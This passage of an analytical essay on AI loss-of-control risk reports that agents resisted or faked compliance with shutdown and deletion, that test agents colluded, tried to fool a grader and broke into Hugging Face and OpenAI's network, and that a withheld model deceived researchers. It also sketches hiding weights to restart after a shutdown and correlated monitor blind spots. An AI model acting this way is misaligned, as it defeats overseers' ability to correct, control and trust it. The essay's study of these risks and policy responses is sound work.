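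An agent that stops too readily is also a problem, because anyone could stop it. In trials where agents could not check whether a stop request was genuine, Biyani and colleagues planted false requests in files that the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32, and Claude Fable 5 for one. But Fable 5 ignored 23% of the genuine requests on the command-line tasks. It ignored none when it could check them. Some apparent resistance may therefore be reasonable suspicion, which better engineering can reduce.

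Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) got much worse results in *SurvAIval*. In their scenarios, a simulated person leaves an agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept deletion or hand its work to a replacement. Across 15 models, agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome the person needed in 26.4% of episodes. In 70% of those, the outcome never happened. In 43% of them, the agent appeared to comply in the conversation but, according to the log, had never taken the step it promised or claimed to have taken.

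Zhang and colleagues define self-preservation broadly enough to include open objections and even handing the decision back to the person, which a cautious employee might also do. The agents sometimes cited the task and sometimes their own fate, but their stated reasons may not be the real causes. Agents blocked the outcome in 24% of episodes when threatened with deletion and in 12% when threatened with restriction. The difference might reflect concern for their own survival, or only that a restricted agent can still do some of its work.

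Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate in this test, 64%, yet it disobeyed at most about 1% of Biyani and colleagues' verifiable stop requests in each setting. The tests differ in many ways, but a likely reason is that the agent was given an order in Biyani and colleagues' test and left to decide in this one. If so, people who want to remain able to correct agents should be especially careful about delegating decisions that concern the agents themselves.

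### Can they copy themselves?

If a system copied itself to computers its operators couldn't reach, they could no longer correct it or shut it down. The two replication studies that Uuk and colleagues assessed had conflicting results, and neither showed a model sustaining copies of itself without human help under realistic conditions. Bengio and colleagues report that models did well at some of the tasks involved in replication but could not reliably do others, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. In one laboratory study, a model copied files that researchers had told it were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

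These results are of limited use now because Bengio and colleagues show component scores only for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which later models have long since surpassed.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an agent has to keep a service available while its running copies keep disappearing. Replacing them shows that the agent can make copies, but it is also what the agent was told to do. Making more copies than the service needs would be better evidence of a dangerous propensity, so the test counts extra copies separately.

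### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test in which agents must break into software and retrieve a secret code as proof. The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and OpenAI intended them to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

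The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. A flaw in the test made many of their tasks impossible. They soon worked out what the secret codes should be, but expected the grading program to reject codes obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on agents searching for solutions. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how agents had obtained the codes, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

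Neither explanation involves a wish to survive or rule. Yet some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials that might help the group, much as instrumental convergence predicts. Agents also adopted one another's goals. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

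Thorstad has argued that the standard examples of badly learned goals come from very simple systems, but this one came from one of the most capable models of its time. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had reinforced it. This example does not undermine Thorstad's larger point that such errors are a long way from catastrophe.

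Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. One team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who responded to an outage in early July didn't understand how significant this was. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests, but the agents were communicating again by 8 July.

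The incident ended in stages. Many of the agents' runs stopped on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine. According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face's security team, helped by its own AI agents, detected and stopped the activity on its systems. Meanwhile, agents broke into part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise the alarm that led to a full investigation until 19 July, and OpenAI began stopping the tests that day. It later reported deactivating and encrypting the internal model mainly responsible.

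OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It falls well short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because people stopped the agents with tolerable disruption. OpenAI had to delay some training runs, but the model was an unreleased research model that no customer relied on. The delivery firm's scheduler never attacked anyone, but it would be far harder to switch off.

METR's account has its own limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report. They had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. This is some evidence for the argument's second premise, since even experts investigating a known incident couldn't read the full record of what the agents under investigation had done.

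### A problem that shrank

Newer models can also behave better than older ones, at least in tests. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a self-preservation rate of 4%, compared with 64% for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A low rate is less reassuring if the model can tell that it is being tested, as Claude 4.6 often could. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was being tested.

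Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of situations it takes to be real and in 2% of those it takes to be tests. If it takes 97% of test trials to be tests, it will misbehave in about 3% of trials, and its developers may think they have almost solved the problem. Gemini 4 Argon may be nothing like this model, but a low rate of misbehavior in tests can't establish that, so developers also need evidence from real use.

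### Which premises the evidence supports

Much of this evidence concerns the premise that the power-seeking version needs in addition to the numbered five, that some highly capable systems will be misaligned and act accordingly. The rest is spread unevenly:

| Finding | Premise | Bearing |
|---|---|---|
| Agents resisted giving up access or computing power in 69% of Zhang and colleagues' episodes of that type | 1, growing resources | Supports it, in simulations |
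| Agents in the July incident collected credentials and access | 1, growing resources | Supports it, though they soon lost the access |
| Agents appeared to comply but never took the promised step | 2, ability outgrows checking | Supports it where people read only the conversation |
| OpenAI took weeks to recognise what its agents were doing | 2, ability outgrows checking | Supports it, though poor communication between staff contributed |
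| Self-preservation fell from 64% in Gemini 3.1 Pro to 4% in Gemini 4 Argon | 4, correction falls behind | Counts against it, if the fall holds outside tests |
| Replication tests gave mixed results on older models | 5, point of no return | Gives it little support |
| People stopped the July attack | 5, point of no return | Shows that those agents had not passed it |
| Most models obeyed nearly all verifiable stop requests | Misaligned systems will act accordingly | Counts against it for simple orders |
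| Uuk and colleagues found weak evidence for most dangerous properties | Misaligned systems will act accordingly | Gives it weak support |

None of these findings tests the third premise, dependence, for which the studies of deskilling are more relevant. The findings also provide little evidence for or against the fourth premise, which concerns how quickly people's ability to correct models changes, because most of the tests measure how often models misbehave at one time. In the July incident, about seven weeks passed between the first sighting of the agents' messages and the alarm on 19 July. If that interval grew longer over a series of comparable incidents, it would be good evidence that correction was getting harder.

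## The reply that people can step in before it is too late

OpenAI and Hugging Face stopped the July attack once their staff understood what the agents were doing. Some critics of the loss-of-control argument expect people to stop more dangerous systems too. They argue that these systems could do irreversible harm only after people had made a series of bad decisions.

### Five chances to intervene

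Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this reply from books and articles for the general public. They call it the checkpoints for intervention argument:

1. Before a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, it would have to pass several checkpoints.
2. These include whether people build it, whether they give up control of the resources it needs, whether they fully automate the economy, whether they give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and whether they shut it down once it becomes a threat.
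3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent the danger or reduce it.

So people can prevent a catastrophe by making the right decisions.

The psychologist Steven Pinker relied on the first checkpoint. He accepted that one can imagine a malevolent, tamperproof computer with unlimited power, but advised, "don't build one". Blake Richards and three colleagues relied mainly on the next three in *Noema* magazine in 2023. They argued that a superintelligence would need people to supply it with energy and chips until the whole economy ran without human labour, and that it could do physical harm only with access to the right infrastructure. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, relied on the last checkpoint in 2016. He asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" and expected them to turn the computers off.

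By 2023, Schmidt was calling AI an existential risk, though Swoboda and colleagues note that he was more worried about malicious use than about superintelligence. That worry is compatible with his earlier remark, since an off switch doesn't prevent misuse by the person who controls it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he co-wrote in 2025, is harder to reconcile with that remark, because it argues that people may come to depend on AI systems too much to switch them off.

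The argument's conclusion is only that people *can* prevent a catastrophe. To be reassured, we also need to know that they are likely to use at least one of their opportunities. Suppose they have a 30% chance of missing each of the five checkpoints. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of missing all five is about 0.2%. But suppose instead that there is a 20% chance of intense international competition, and that people have a 90% chance of missing each checkpoint if it occurs and a 15% chance if it doesn't. The average for each checkpoint is still 30%, but the chance of missing all five is about 12%. Competition could well have this effect, because a government that feared falling behind would have the same reason to build the system, automate its economy and put AI in charge of weapons.

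### What AI needs from people

AI systems can't yet keep themselves running. People make the chips, maintain the power stations and replace the parts that fail in data centres. A system that killed those people today would soon stop working, however intelligent it was. Richards and colleagues therefore expect a superintelligence to preserve humanity, which it would need as much as people need the plants that produce oxygen.

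To do without people, an AI system would need robots that could mine metals, build factories and repair one another. Setting this up would probably take years, and people would see it happening. This version of the reply is stronger than Schmidt's, which requires people to notice that a system has turned against them. The system might conceal that, but mines and factories are hard to hide.

An AI system that needs people doesn't have to obey them. People need plants, but they still clear forests and breed crops to suit themselves. Samuel Butler expected machines to need people too, and to keep them as domestic animals. AI's dependence on people is a good reason to doubt that it would kill everyone soon, but a much weaker reason to think people could correct it.

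An AI system could also pay people for the work it needs. A technician who replaces a failed hard disk may not know what the computer is doing. Technicians could stop a system only if they knew of the danger and acted together, and by then shutting down the data centre might also shut down their local hospital.

No one is likely to face a single decision about whether to automate the whole economy. The owner of a warehouse decides whether to buy robots for that warehouse, and thousands of such decisions could add up to an automated economy that nobody chose. Governments could create a checkpoint, for instance by requiring power stations and chip factories to keep enough human staff to run them. Without such a rule, AI would need people less with each job that robots learned to do, so its need for people would offer less protection over time.

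### Before and after superintelligence

Swoboda and colleagues separate the decision to build a superintelligence from four later checkpoints, in which they put little trust. By definition, a superintelligence would be far better than people at planning and persuasion. It could make money on financial markets, sway public opinion with fake content, and hack into military networks without anyone giving it access. It could also prepare for a shutdown by copying itself, or by becoming so embedded in power grids and banks that switching it off would cause widespread disruption.

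The checkpoints argument accepts, for the sake of argument, that people might build a superintelligence, so its defenders can't object to this answer by saying that no system would be so intelligent. The answer may still seem to assume what it needs to prove, since many critics doubt that any AI system could do these things.

Critics can object that superior intelligence doesn't guarantee success. A superintelligent system would be better than people at hacking, but it may find nothing to hack in a missile launcher that works only when two officers turn keys. Gruetzemacher recommends safeguards that rely on physical and mathematical limits, which no amount of intelligence can overcome. For example, robots could have hardware that stops them working unless they regularly receive a cryptographic code from equipment under human control. An AI system would then have to deceive or persuade people,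 which is less certain to work and more likely to expose it. Because nobody knows how persuasive a superintelligence would be, Swoboda and colleagues show only that the later checkpoints could fail, not that they almost certainly would.

Although they think a superintelligence would probably find ways to acquire resources without human assistance, one of their examples, making money on financial markets, supports Richards and colleagues. The money would be useful only if people sold the system chips and electricity, so it would still need people's help, though they might not have to know whom they were helping.

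The answer also applies only to superintelligence. A system could become hard to correct long before it reaches that level because stopping it would cause losses, as happened with the delivery firm's scheduler.

Swoboda and colleagues think the decision to build a superintelligence is a more promising checkpoint, but only if people can recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and agree not to. New models' abilities have often surprised their developers, and methods for examining a model's inner workings can produce plausible but misleading explanations. When the Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading developer joined it. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that developers probably won't hold back when the stakes are higher. But the decision may come up more than once, because developers build and test a series of models, and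 bad results from one could persuade them not to build the next.

### Who could switch a system off?

If people did notice a dangerous system, somebody would need the authority to stop it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents from leading developers to model how a typical developer controls the AI agents that write its code. The documents describe monitoring and access controls in some detail, but they don't identify anyone with the authority to pause or restrict the agents. They identify someone who can temporarily expand a model's use before an audit, but nobody who can reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues accept that companies may have such people without disclosing it.

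The monitoring in their model can also lag 30 minutes behind the agents. An agent that changed the code every ten seconds would make 180 changes in that time, so a correct order to stop it could come too late.

Two bills in the US Congress would require developers to build off switches, but they differ on who could use them. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. According to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, in consultation with two other senior officials, could order a developer to slow or stop a system that could cause catastrophic harm.

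Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave that decision to the companies. A company would probably know more about the fault and could act faster, but it would also lose revenue by stopping, and other people would suffer much of the harm if it waited.

The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September and that Senator Rand Paul blocked it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. A hospital with faulty software would want a switch, so this is a weak objection to having one, though it is a better objection to using it before the hospital has another way to check prescriptions.

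An off switch also works only on computers that somebody can reach. A company can stop a chatbot that runs in its own data centres. But if it has published the model's weights, thousands of people may have copies, and each of them can stop only their own. They could also remove any shutdown mechanism the developer had built in. A government could ban companies in its own country from using the model, but not companies abroad. The largest models need a lot of hardware, so investigators could probably find many of the important copies by looking for large data centres. It would be harder to stop a system that had copied itself in secret, because nobody would know how many copies to look for.

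### What emergency measures would cost

If people couldn't stop a system directly, they could cut off what it runs on. Gruetzemacher identifies five kinds of infrastructure that an AI system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. Emergency measures fall into three classes:

| Class | Measures | Likely cost of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monitor more closely, isolate a system, or shut down at most one data centre | Mostly local |
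| 1 | Shut down groups of data centres, disconnect networks, disable robots | Severe economic damage and possibly the collapse of supply chains |
| 2 | Shut down power and factories over wide areas | Disruption of medical care, food and water, probably for billions of people |

Only the highest political leaders could authorise the last class, and Gruetzemacher thinks they should do so only if they are extremely confident that the danger is real. To contain a system that had spread widely abroad, a country would need other countries to cooperate or would have to violate their sovereignty.

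The system might also restart when people restored the power. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that hides pieces of its weights on consumer devices, with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system once the emergency measures end. This is hypothetical, and such a system might run extremely slowly. But the possibility could force people to continue a very costly shutdown while they searched for hidden copies.

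Gruetzemacher suggests that the more drastic measures become justified once an incident has done about as much damage as the measures would. This could mean waiting too long. Suppose the total damage starts at 1 unit and doubles every day, and a shutdown would itself do 100 units of damage. Under this rule, the authorities would wait almost a week, and the total damage would be 200, compared with 101 if they had acted immediately. But if the incident would have stopped at 5 without a shutdown, acting immediately would have done almost 100 more units of damage than not acting. The best time to act depends on how much damage is still to come, which people in an emergency may be unable to predict.

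For accidents that unfold too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall sharply. Nobody has to give an order, so indecision can't delay them. Gruetzemacher also counts gradual dependence on AI as an accidental loss of control, but circuit breakers would work poorly there. Dependence may grow for years without a sudden change to trip them, and patients can't go without a hospital as easily as investors can go an hour without trading.

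Governments could make a shutdown less harmful by preparing supplies of food and medicine, which would also make leaders more willing to order one. Gruetzemacher adds that credible preparations might deter a misaligned system from trying to take control.

People would also have to agree on how serious a situation was. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale that runs from level 0, where nobody has observed any warning signs, to level 5, where corrective measures have failed and the harm is widespread. At level 1, warning signs appear only in research and controlled tests. Level 4 includes cases that combine at least three warning signs, such as deception and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, and cause measurable harm. The July incident is hard to place because it began in a test, as at level 1, but the agents broke into a real company's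 systems and showed several warning signs, as at level 4. The scale doesn't yet include specific countermeasures, which the institute leaves to later publications.

### OpenAI withholds a model

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal reported that, in tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond the tasks they had given it (summarised in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

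All three steps of correction worked here. Researchers noticed the problem, OpenAI decided against a release it had planned for October, and the decision took effect. Swoboda and colleagues doubted that developers would recognise a dangerous model or hold back under competitive pressure, and this case counts against both doubts. It also suggests that someone at the company has the authority to withhold a model, whether or not public documents identify them.

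But the conditions were unusually favourable. No customer depended on GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it still had a new model to sell. Tests also revealed GPT-6.1 Astra's misbehaviour, whereas a system waiting for a better opportunity might have passed them. And OpenAI had already built the model, so declining to sell it doesn't erase it or prevent the company's own staff from using it. The decision therefore supports Pinker's advice less than it supports the narrower claim that companies can keep a model from the public.

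### From calls for a slowdown to law

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the industry must slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day, and Elon Musk added his support, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. The industry had responded very differently to the pause proposed in 2023.

It is less clear what these companies would accept. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticises a draft bill, leaked in October, that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim considers the bill much weaker than the competing FRONTIER Act and thinks it might even make the release of a dangerous model legally harder to prevent than it is now. A company can sincerely want a slowdown and still refuse to slow down alone, for the same reason that neither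 insurer in the earlier example would keep its checkers unless the other had to. Such a company should want a strong rule that binds everyone, which is why a weak draft is disappointing.

On 29 September, six leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and not legally binding, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026). At the time, the White House was considering whether to give it legal force (Open Magazine, 2026, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). The government has since told developers to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

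Auditors could help people notice problems. But if an auditor found a dangerous fault and the company disagreed, the accord couldn't force the company to stop. Two weeks before the signing, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and many other organisations had urged the Senate to make independent audits mandatory, because companies decide how far voluntary commitments go.

Congress could give the government that power. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models:

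| Proposal | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of the three is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as, in effect, a formal version of the Trump administration's current approach. The government may therefore already have more influence over releases than the voluntary accord suggests. It can use informal influence more quickly than a new law, but a later administration could also abandon that influence more easily.

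The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the first checkpoint, because the regulator could in effect forbid AI research that runs entirely without people. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the need for correction doubled every year, as in the illustrative model, it would be 2.8 times as large by then.

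Another bill would go further and follow Pinker's advice literally. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Other countries would still be free to build superintelligence under an American ban.

Congress had moved slowly before these proposals appeared. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer but that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Senators in both parties expected no early vote on the Senate's bills either. Stanciuc quotes Senator Mark Warner's explanation: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." The July attack had not yet led Congress to act, even though it was the kind of warning that leaves time to respond.

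## The replies that AI is a normal technology and that many AIs would hold each other in check

Sceptics who make the checkpoints reply accept that AI systems could become dangerous but expect people to stop them in time. Other sceptics reject more of the loss-of-control argument. Some expect AI to spread as slowly as electricity did, and others expect many AI systems to restrain one another. One economist argues that even a hostile superintelligence would probably gain more by sparing people than by destroying them.

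### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, and they think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs.

Their prediction depends on distinguishing between methods, applications and adoption. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies use it to build applications, such as a program that drafts contracts. People then adopt the applications and reorganise their work around them. A laboratory can produce a new method quickly, but law firms may still need years to learn which contracts they can trust the program to draft. Electricity barely affected productivity for nearly 40 years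 after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, because factory owners gained little until they rearranged their buildings around production lines.

Adoption is even slower where mistakes have serious consequences. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors who had already spotted the illness.

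### How fast is adoption in 2026?

The best figures available to Narayanan and Kapoor, from August 2024, showed that about 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. More recent figures also show that use is widespread but light. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) cites Census Bureau surveys showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, though over 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily.

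Ability has risen much faster. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about 16 times as high.

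These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that adoption lags well behind ability. But the index weakens their argument that AI does best on the tests least like real work, because its projects are ones that clients paid for. New methods may be turning into useful work faster than they expected, even if most firms haven't yet taken advantage of them.

The share of firms that use AI is also a poor measure of dependence. If 25 of a town's 100 firms use AI, including its only bank and its electricity supplier, the other 75 depend on AI too. Gradual adoption now doesn't guarantee gradual adoption later. The essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies.

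Slow adoption gives people more time to prepare, but organisations that are slow to adopt AI may be just as slow to learn how to check it. In the earlier illustrative model, the need for correction overtook the capacity for it after five years. If slow institutions halved both growth rates, this would happen after ten years. If they slowed only the growth in need, and slowed it enough, it would never happen.

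### Capability without power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that AI must therefore gain power, meaning the ability to change its environment. Many safety researchers try to give powerful systems good goals, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from becoming powerful.

For example, a company might let an AI system pay only approved suppliers, cap its spending at $10,000 a day and hold each payment for a day so that staff can cancel it. Security engineers call this "least privilege", because the system gets only the access its task requires. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many such limits lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They don't want a person to approve every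 action, because the person would end up approving actions without checking them or the firm would lose business to less careful rivals.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect systems to earn trust gradually. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits this account well. A system that behaved well until it had enough power would pass the early tests, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help people detect it. The UK AI Security Institute has found that models are becoming harder to monitor, which makes that expectation less reassuring.

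The 2025 follow-up locates the risks of AI in its deployment, not its development. Incidents in summer 2026 count against this. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models, one of them an internal research model, hacked into three other organisations during testing, and that Meta disclosed a similar case in August. OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that these companies failed to apply least privilege and that people switched off some of the safeguards. That seems fair, but it means that developers need strict controls from the first test, and that rapid progress in the laboratory is more dangerous than the follow-up suggests.

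The original essay leaves out military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor say needs a separate analysis. This is a large gap, because armed forces have strong reasons to deliberately give AI systems power and no common regulator to restrain them.

### Would people become supervisors of AI?

As machines took over manual work, factory workers moved into monitoring assembly lines, checking quality and dealing with breakdowns. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar shift with AI, in which more and more human work consists of telling AI systems exactly what to do and checking that they do it. They think the market will drive most of this change, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business.

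Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of market pressure for safety is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber, whose self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell the unit. As a counterexample, they note that social media companies neglected safety and prospered, partly because it is much harder to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm than a crash to a car. Market pressure therefore works best where people can easily notice faults. A slow loss of influence over government or culture would be more like the harms of social media than a car crash.

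Software engineering is an early test of how AI affects jobs because few regulations protect it. In a 2026 essay quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the evidence already refutes the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it reaches a certain level of ability. The pseudonymous blogger theahura replies in *AI is not a normal technology* (2026) that nobody has explained why AI couldn't learn to do everything people do, including managing other AI systems. If it could, firms would no longer need human skill to supervise AI.

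Companies might still employ people to supervise AI because the law required it, or because customers wanted a person to be responsible. But a supervisor who can't find the faults doesn't provide much control, and the novice programmers who learned with AI help were worse at finding them. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the jobs people will have, and those people could still be unable to correct the systems they supervise.

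### The case for resilience

If nobody can predict which harms AI will cause, it makes sense to prepare for many of them. The aim is what Narayanan and Kapoor call *resilience*, a society's ability to absorb shocks and keep working. They recommend early warning systems, mandatory accident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger defences for critical infrastructure. Most of these would help whether or not AI turned out to be a normal technology.

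"AI as Normal Technology" opposes limiting advanced AI to a few companies. If thousands of applications relied on the same model, a flaw in it would affect them all, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many computers ran Windows. The paper therefore favours more competition and the release of models that anyone can download. It acknowledges that these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control, so it advises governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

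Once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Releasing weights therefore goes against David Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse, which most of the resilience programme follows. A government that wanted to keep its options open could encourage competition between companies while delaying the release of the most capable models' weights.

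Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still consider resilience the most neglected defence and alignment only one part of what is needed. In the 2025 follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor said that self-improving AI systems would not become superintelligent, because they would still face obstacles in the outside world. Narayanan (2026) is more conditional in *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he says that their framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity" and gives recursive self-improvement as an example. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic is therefore relevant to their view, although people still do the most important parts of training there.

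### A balance among many AIs

Stories about an AI takeover usually involve one system, or one group of systems, that gets far ahead of everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson argued against this scenario in a 2008 debate with the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He expected progress to come from many small improvements, which companies would copy from one another or buy and sell, so no single project would get far ahead of the others.

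Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, gives a different reason in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects companies to develop advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a limited task and limited resources. A service that designs circuits doesn't need access to the power grid, and a second service can check its designs. Together, these services could do whatever people might want from a superintelligence without forming a single agent with one goal.

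The services might conspire against people, but Drexler thinks designers can prevent this by training systems differently from one another, giving them competing roles, rewarding them for exposing one another's errors and preventing them from carrying memories from one task to the next. A conspiracy among AI systems, like a price-fixing ring, becomes harder to sustain as it grows, because each new member might betray it. If Hanson or Drexler is right, no system would have much chance of gaining near-absolute power, and Tarsney's work suggests that most systems would then have far less reason to seek it.

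AIs are worse at checking each other if they have a lot in common. Suppose three AI monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, only one dangerous action in a thousand gets past all three. But if a flaw in their shared training data makes them all miss the same 8%, the second and third monitors add very little. Companies often build many products on one model, and rival developers train on much of the same text.

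Collusion also looks easier than it did in 2019. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents cooperated even though they were supposed to work in isolation. Drexler could fairly say that OpenAI had not set up the safeguards he describes, since the agents had similar tasks and no reason to betray one another. But companies increasingly want agents that remember past work and cooperate on long projects, and Drexler would restrict both features.

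Even a stable balance of power among AIs might not protect people. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria were each strong enough to restrain the others, and they preserved that balance by dividing up Poland, which was not an independent state again for over a century. AI systems that held each other in check could likewise agree to divide up resources that belonged to people.

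Hanson replies that people should rely on law. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he points out that someone choosing a foreign country to retire to would care more whether it protected them from theft than whether its citizens shared their values. AI systems that traded with one another would need laws to protect their property, and might hesitate to weaken those laws by robbing people. This would help people only if the law continued to count them as owners. English courts, for example, protected property for centuries while treating most of a married woman's belongings as her husband's.

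A balance of power among AI systems could also make correction harder. If three countries each rely on AI for defence, any country that switches its system off to repair a fault is exposed to the other two. The rivalry that prevents one system from taking over also gives each country a reason to keep a faulty system running. So the reply that many AIs would hold each other in check works better against the power-seeking version of the argument than against the version in which people hand power over.

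### Why a hostile superintelligence might spare people

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, grants much of what the sceptics above deny. The paper assumes a superintelligence that wants resources and gives no weight to human welfare. It might want zinc to make paperclips, for instance, and people own the zinc. Thompson then makes people's position worse one step at a time:

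1. People can punish theft. If punishing the AI costs them less than letting it steal, they will do it, so the AI does better by buying the zinc.
2. People can't punish the AI, but they can move to an area that a rival AI controls. If the local AI took everything, they would leave and it would get little zinc in future, so it takes only a share.
3. People can't leave either. The AI still wants the zinc they will produce next year, so it taxes them lightly enough that they keep working.
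4. The AI has only one opportunity to take anything. People produce just enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance.

The third step draws on the economist Mancur Olson's theory that a bandit who stays to rule a village has reason to let it prosper, unlike one who is passing through. The fourth comes from research on how people traded with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

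In the second and third steps, the result depends on the AI's patience. Let S be what it gets by taking everything this year, s what it gets in each later year if it does so, and T what it gets every year by taking only a share. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value it places on a unit of zinc next year compared with a unit now. The AI takes only a share if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

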